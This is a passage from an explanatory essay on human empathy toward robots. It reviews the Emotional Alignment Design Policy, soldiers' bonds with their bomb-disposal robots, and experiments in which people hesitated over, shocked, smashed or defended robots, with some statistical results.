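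Darling has mostly tried to predict what people will feel and what they will then demand. The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Jeff Sebo are more interested in making those feelings trustworthy. *The Emotional Alignment Design Policy* (2025) proposed that designers should make artificial entities evoke emotional reactions that fit the entities' real capacities and moral status, an idea Schwitzgebel had first suggested with Mara Garza in 2015. If designers did this, people could let their feelings guide how they treat a machine without going far wrong.

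People overshoot when they respond to a thing as if it had more moral status, or a richer capacity for welfare, than it has, and undershoot when they respond as if it had less. As an example of undershooting, Schwitzgebel and Sebo imagined an AI system in a plain box that has all the interests of a human adult and longs to live, but can only display a standard prompt asking whether to delete the program. They also warned about reactions of the wrong kind, for example to a miserable system built to sound content. These distinctions make no sense to a strict relationalist, for whom a thing may have no moral status independent of how people relate to it.

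If the minesweeper felt nothing, the colonel showed more concern for it than it warranted. Tilden had tried to prevent this with his rule against cute minesweepers, but what moved the colonel was the robot carrying on with its remaining legs, which was the purpose of the design. Tilden could have hidden the legs under a skirt, which might have tangled them, or made the robot stop after a few blasts, which would have left mines in the ground. Schwitzgebel and Sebo accept that the policy may need exceptions where following it has serious enough drawbacks, and clearing mines seems a good candidate.

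It is harder to know what reaction would be fitting with newer AI systems. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the policy assumes someone can assess a system's moral standing with reasonable confidence. Schwitzgebel and Sebo had tried to address this by asking that designs convey the uncertainty. A language model might answer questions about its own status by explaining why experts disagree, and designers might give more expressive features to systems that are more likely to matter morally. The review recommends more restraint and says that, while the uncertainty lasts, designers should avoid interfaces that lead users to infer consciousness from humanlike behavior or from a system's reports about itself. It also discusses Schwitzgebel's companion proposal that developers avoid, as far as possible, building systems whose standing is radically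 unclear. Bryson would rule out more than that, having concluded in *Patiency Is Not a Virtue* that we are "obliged not to build AI we are obliged to".

People may feel for a machine even when they correctly believe that it is not sentient. Schwitzgebel and Sebo described a machine with an expressive face and a label stating that it is not sentient, whose user believes the label but feels for the machine anyway. The colonel was probably in much the same position, though his robot had no label. Schwitzgebel and Sebo also saw a risk, in what they called the "Darling-Kant point", that people who regularly suppress their pity for machines might gradually lose some of it for humans and animals. An officer in charge of such robots could then either give in to his pity and leave mines in the ground, or train himself and his soldiers to ignore it, at the risk of weakening their pity for humans and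 animals.

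## Soldiers, experiments and the limits of empathy for robots, 2005 to 2026

Darling used one man's reaction, reported second-hand, to show that people feel for machines. Researchers have since gathered better evidence for the general claim, though rarely in situations like the colonel's. They have measured four things that are easy to confuse: what people report feeling, how their bodies respond, how long they hesitate before hurting a robot, and whether they refuse to hurt it when refusing means giving something up. The colonel reportedly acted on his distress, but he gave up very little by doing so, because he could simply order the test stopped.

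### Soldiers and the robots they send ahead

Bomb-disposal troops have more reason than most people to grow fond of a robot, because it goes where they would otherwise have to go. Carpenter (2013) interviewed 23 of them from across the US military for *The Quiet Professional*, which cites Garreau's Post article among the news reports of soldiers bonding with their robots.

All 23 defined a robot as a tool, a machine or a mechanical system, but many named theirs and called it "he" or "she". A sergeant whom Carpenter calls Brady talked to his robot, Elly, while he used it to take explosives apart. Another team slept in their truck with the robot in the aisle, and named it Danielle so that the youngest man would have a woman to cuddle with. Ben, from the Air Force, felt a sense of loss when something happened to a robot, but far less than when a friend was wounded. After a bomb wrecked a robot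 that one of his friends was operating, someone put up a sign at the base to ask the friend by name why he had killed it. Jed, a Navy team leader, said "Poor little fella" of a robot hit by a bomb. He remembered being angry and a little melancholy, but also glad that the bomb had hit the robot and not his team.

According to Armed Forces Journal's *Robots on the battlefield* (2007), soldiers in Iraq and Afghanistan gave their scout robots honorary promotions and "Purple Hearts", after the medal for wounded American troops. Carpenter said some soldiers told her they had held a funeral, according to Armstrong's *Emotional attachment to robots could affect outcome on battlefield*. It is hard to tell how much of this was grief. Carpenter's interviewees mostly described naming the robots as a joke, and also attributed it to boredom and loneliness. One of them, Aaron, said that if his team felt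 anything towards a robot, it was usually anger and frustration, because the machines kept losing their radio link.

The colonel's story is about a decision, and Carpenter's interviews give it little support on that point. She asked soldiers about moments when a robot was in immediate danger, and they said the danger did not affect their decisions. Brady came closest to an exception, answering "yes and no". He always put human lives first, and he had spare robots. But every robot had its quirks, and if he lost one after four months he would have to learn to handle another. That gave him a reason to look after a robot that had little to do with pity. Wade was just as practical about his robot, which he called Fido and cared for as well as he did his team. He said that if something happened to the robot, "it was your turn".

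Unlike the colonel, these soldiers were choosing between a robot and a person. Their robots also moved only when an operator drove them, and some operators thought of the robots as extensions of their own hands, whereas Tilden's walked by itself. The interviews therefore don't make the colonel's reaction less believable, but they do make it less likely that such pity often keeps robots out of danger in war.

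Even that conclusion depends on what soldiers were willing to tell an interviewer. Few would want to admit that they had put a colleague at risk by sparing a machine, and Carpenter did not watch them at work. She acknowledged that she had learned more about soldiers' feelings than about their decisions. She also worried that the answer might change once the military adopted robots that looked more like people or animals.

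### The dinosaur workshop

Darling ran a test at the LIFT conference in 2013 using Pleos, toy robot dinosaurs that respond to touch. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Should Robots Have Rights?*, which draws on a BBC report, participants played with the dinosaurs for an hour. Darling then handed out knives, hatchets and other weapons and told them to attack the toys, but they refused. She offered to let them save their own dinosaur by destroying someone else's, and they refused again. Finally, she said all the dinosaurs would be destroyed unless somebody destroyed one. One man struck a Pleo with a hatchet, and the room went silent for a few seconds. Robohub's *Giving rights to robots with Kate Darling* (2013) confirms that it was the only one destroyed.

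Darling's workshop was a demonstration rather than an experiment because it had no comparison group. No one was asked to take a hatchet to a Pleo they had just met, or to a stuffed dinosaur they had played with for an hour. According to *Kate Darling on Robot Ethics*, a lawyer, Andy Sellars, raised the comparison with stuffed toys at Darling's talk later that year. She replied that children do distinguish between robots and stuffed animals, which may be true but does not show what the adults in her workshop would have done. The participants could also see one another refuse, and anyone willing to swing the hatchet would have had to do it in front of people who had just spent an hour playing with the toys. Some may also have disliked smashing an expensive object.

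Until the last threat, the participants lost nothing by refusing. When refusing meant losing all the dinosaurs, one participant gave in and struck one, perhaps to save the other five. His blow could be evidence of attachment as easily as of its limits. Darling called for more experimental work on how people bond with robots.

### Hesitating over a mechanical insect

Two years later she published her own experiment in *Empathic concern and the effect of stories in human-robot interaction* (Darling, Nandy and Breazeal, 2015), which asked 101 people, aged 18 to 57, to hit a Hexbug Nano with a mallet. The Hexbug is a small toy that scurries like an insect, so it is the closest laboratory match to Tilden's stick-insect robot. It was also cheap enough for the researchers to give one to every participant.

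The researchers randomly divided the participants into six groups of 16 to 18. Half of the groups first watched a moving Hexbug and half a motionless one. Within each half, one group got no story, one read about a friendly bug called Frank whose favorite color was red, and one read about an unnamed "object" that had got out of the building the week before and had behaved oddly ever since. The experimenter then told each participant to strike the Hexbug with a mallet. The researchers timed how long each participant took to strike after the instruction ended. They gave anyone who refused a time one second longer than the longest they had measured, and did not report how many people refused.

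| Comparison | Mean hesitation | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Frank story / no story | 5.44 / 3.53 seconds | Yes, narrowly |
| "Object" story / no story | 6.06 / 3.53 seconds | Yes, narrowly |
| Moving / motionless | 4.84 / 5.13 seconds | No |
| Any story / no story, motionless robot | 6.45 / 2.58 seconds | Yes |
| Any story / no story, moving robot | 5.05 / 4.44 seconds | No |
| High / low empathic concern | 6.39 / 3.55 seconds | Yes |

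A backstory made people wait about two seconds longer, even when it gave the robot no name or personality. The p-values for the two stories were just under 0.05 on one-sided tests, so that result could easily fail to replicate. There is much stronger evidence for the difference with the motionless robot, which remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

People may also hesitate because they are confused or don't want to break something, so the researchers gave participants a standard questionnaire on empathic concern, the tendency to feel compassion for others. Those in the upper half hesitated almost three seconds longer than those in the lower half. Among people who saw a motionless robot, hesitation rose with empathic concern if they had read a story (a correlation of 0.37) but not if they hadn't (−0.12). Empathy was therefore probably at least part of the reason they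 hesitated.

Movement made no overall difference, which is awkward for Darling, who had used the colonel's reaction to argue that people respond to anything that moves by itself. She and her colleagues suggested that some participants disliked bugs, or that the toy's simple scurrying disappointed people who had just read about Frank's adventures. But a Hexbug is never hurt and never struggles. The colonel had watched the minesweeper lose its legs, so he was responding to a backstory as well as a moving machine. If the experiment is a guide, what had happened to the robot may have affected him at least as much as the way it crawled.

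Delaying for a few seconds is also very different from calling off a test. In *Hit the Robot on the Head With This Mallet*, Riddoch and Cross (2021) gave people the instruction in the title. Most did not protest, and most stood up to do it within 25 seconds. Three people each objected three times, and the researchers then stopped and counted them as having refused.

### People who shocked and smashed robots

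The strongest evidence on the other side comes from the Technical University of Eindhoven, where Christoph Bartneck and his colleagues ran a version of Milgram's obedience experiment with a robot in place of the actor. *Robot Abuse* (Bartneck, Rosalia and colleagues, 2005) first reported the experiment, and *Exploring the abuse of robots* (Bartneck and Hu, 2008) described it more fully. Twenty students and employees taught word pairs to a robot with an expressive face and moving arms, and gave it an electric shock for each mistake, increasing the shock by 15 volts each time. The robot shook, begged them to stop and said the shocks were hurting it. If a participant wanted to stop, the experimenter urged them up to three times to continue.

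All 20 participants gave the robot the maximum shock of 450 volts. In the version of Milgram's experiment that Bartneck and Hu copied, where the victim was close by, 40 percent went that far, and the average final shock was 315 volts. Milgram's participants are an imperfect control group, since he tested them decades earlier in another country, but the large gap suggests that people find it much easier to go on hurting a robot than a person. The Eindhoven participants showed compassion for the robot, but they always continued when the experimenter urged them to.

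Bartneck and Hu then asked 25 students to kill a robot. Each student spent three minutes guiding a Crawling Microbug, a small light-seeking toy, with a flashlight. A computer then reported that the robot was too stupid, and the experimenter handed over a hammer, saying the student had to kill it before it could pass on its genes. The experimenter would have stopped after three refusals in a row, but the students damaged all 25 robots, leaving 17 with pieces broken off or worse. Robots that the researchers had adjusted to follow the light badly took about three times as many blows as those that followed it well.

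The number of blows is a poor measure of whether people are more reluctant to destroy a cleverer robot, because one hard blow may be an attempt to kill it quickly. Bartneck and Hu thought some students might have intended this. They had also planned to time the students' hesitation, but a camera fault lost the sound for two thirds of the participants. In a 2007 study, Bartneck timed people who had to switch off a robot. WGBH's *No mercy for robots* (2013) describes it as a talking cat that had played a game alongside them and then begged for its life. According to Darling and her colleagues' summary, people hesitated longer if the robot had seemed intelligent, and especially if it had also been agreeable.

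The students with the hammers were affected by what they were doing. Almost all those whose recordings survived intact giggled or laughed as they did it, as some of Milgram's participants had. One called the robot a "poor boy", and another protested, "This is inhumane!" The colonel used the same word, but the student had been ordered to destroy a crawling machine and could not easily say no, while nobody was urging the colonel to continue. Their reactions could therefore have been equally strong, even though the student's robot was smashed and the colonel's test was halted.

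### What bodies and brains show

Politeness to the experimenter is less likely to affect participants' heart rate or sweating than what they say. Rosenthal-von der Pütten, Krämer and colleagues (2012), in *An Experimental Study on Emotional Reactions Towards a Robot*, therefore measured bodily arousal as well as asking people how they felt. The study had 40 participants, according to Phys.org's *Humans feel empathy for robots* (2013). Each watched one video of a hand treating a Pleo robot kindly and another of a hand torturing it. Their arousal was higher during the torture video, and afterwards they reported more negative feelings, fewer positive ones, and concern for the robot.

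Some participants had played with a Pleo for ten minutes beforehand, and it made no difference. This is weak evidence against the idea that Darling's workshop depended on bonding, though an hour might have an effect that ten minutes does not. The videos also had sound. Scientific American's *Human Hearts Bleed for Abused Robots* mentions crying and choking noises, which could raise anyone's arousal regardless of their source. The minesweeper is not known to have made such noises.

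In the same group's second study, *Neural correlates of empathy towards robots* (2013), Rosenthal-von der Pütten, Schulte and colleagues scanned the brains of 14 people while they watched someone treat a human, a robot or an inanimate object affectionately or violently. Violence towards the human and the robot produced similar activity in limbic structures, which are involved in emotion. Some differences in activity suggested that participants felt more concern for the human. The similarity made headlines, but limbic activity accompanies many emotions, and 14 people are too few to show that two reactions are the same.

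Suzuki, Galli and colleagues (2015), in *Measuring empathy for human and robot hand pain using electroencephalography*, found similarly mixed results when they recorded electrical activity from the scalps of 15 adults looking at pictures of human and robot hands. Some pictures showed painful situations, such as a knife cutting a finger. The later part of a brain response called the P3 was larger for painful pictures of either kind of hand. The earlier part was larger only for painful pictures of the human hand, which the researchers took to mean that empathy for a robot starts more weakly. This difference between human and robot hands fell just short of statistical significance.

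In *Empathy-related individual differences in brain responses to robot and human pain* (2026), Chin, Haring and colleagues showed 39 students photographs of ten human and ten robot faces, with or without a needle piercing the skin or casing. The students rated how much pain each face was feeling, while sensors on their foreheads used light to track blood oxygen in the prefrontal cortex. The students gave the human faces higher pain ratings overall, but the needle raised the ratings by almost exactly the same amount for humans and robots. The sensors picked up no difference between human and robot pain, or between pain and no pain. Because the sensors did not detect a response even to human pain, their readings are very weak evidence about how people respond to robots.

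The ratings measure anthropomorphism more than empathy, because the students judged what the face felt, and a person can rate a robot's pain at four out of five without being upset. But in the same study, people who said they were easily distressed by others' suffering showed a larger prefrontal response to the needle pictures, for both human and robot faces. The brain studies are still weaker evidence of empathy for machines than people's reports of distress when they watch someone mistreat a robot.

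### Stepping in for a robot

The colonel was a bystander who stopped someone else's test, so experiments on bystanders come closer to his position than those in which participants strike robots with mallets. IEEE Spectrum's *Can robots keep humans from abusing other robots?* describes a bystander experiment in which participants saw someone abuse a small yellow Cozmo robot while other robots looked on. Some participants blocked the abuse or told the person to stop. Others only checked on the robot afterwards or murmured "It's OK yellow." Participants were more likely to step in when the other robots acted sad.

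In *Inducing Bystander Interventions During Robot Abuse with Social Mechanisms*, Tan, Vázquez and colleagues (2018) varied whether the robot responded to abuse by shutting down briefly, reacting emotionally or doing nothing. Participants reported the most personal distress when it shut down. This may be the most useful finding for the colonel's story, because it suggests that a machine can upset people by seeming to break, even if it doesn't cry or pull a face. Tilden's robot, however, kept going after it was damaged.

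Marieke Wieringa, a doctoral researcher at Radboud University, had some participants shake a robot that sometimes whimpered, according to heise online's *Study: Can humans feel compassion for robots?* In Radboud University's *Can you feel sorry for a robot?*, she said that people feel guiltier about mistreating a robot that pretends to be distressed. She worried that companies would find a way to make money from this.

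People may also condemn cruelty to a robot as they would cruelty to a person. Bartneck and Keijsers (2020), in *The morality of abusing a robot*, showed participants 16 videos of violence and abuse against a human or a robot, and found no significant difference in how moral they judged the behavior. This need not contradict the behavior of the 20 people who gave a robot the maximum shock, because they were under orders, while these participants were watching someone else misbehave. Viewers may also have been judging the attacker's character.

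None of these experiments reproduced the colonel's test, though doing so would not be hard. Researchers could have people watch a walking robot lose its legs or a wheeled robot lose its wheels, give them a button that stops the test, and vary what they give up by pressing it.

### Does cruelty to robots spread?

None of these studies shows that people who mistreat robots become crueler to one another, as the Kantian argument supposes. Darling and her colleagues' finding about empathic concern suggests that compassionate people hesitate longer before hitting a robot, but it doesn't show that hitting robots makes people less compassionate. The comparison with animals has the same problem. In her 2013 talk, Darling mentioned that some American states look into possible child abuse when someone reports animal abuse in a household. That may be a sensible precaution even if one kind of cruelty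 never causes the other, since a violent person may be violent to everyone.

Bartneck and Hu mentioned an opposing possibility, that people sometimes destroy machines to release aggression. Their experiment did not test this either. They checked afterwards whether the study had harmed the students, and none reported serious concerns, but nobody followed up on how the students treated other people. To find out, researchers would have to randomly assign people to mistreat a robot or do something equally strenuous but harmless, perhaps over several weeks. They would then have to observe how the participants treated people who did not know which group each participant had been in.
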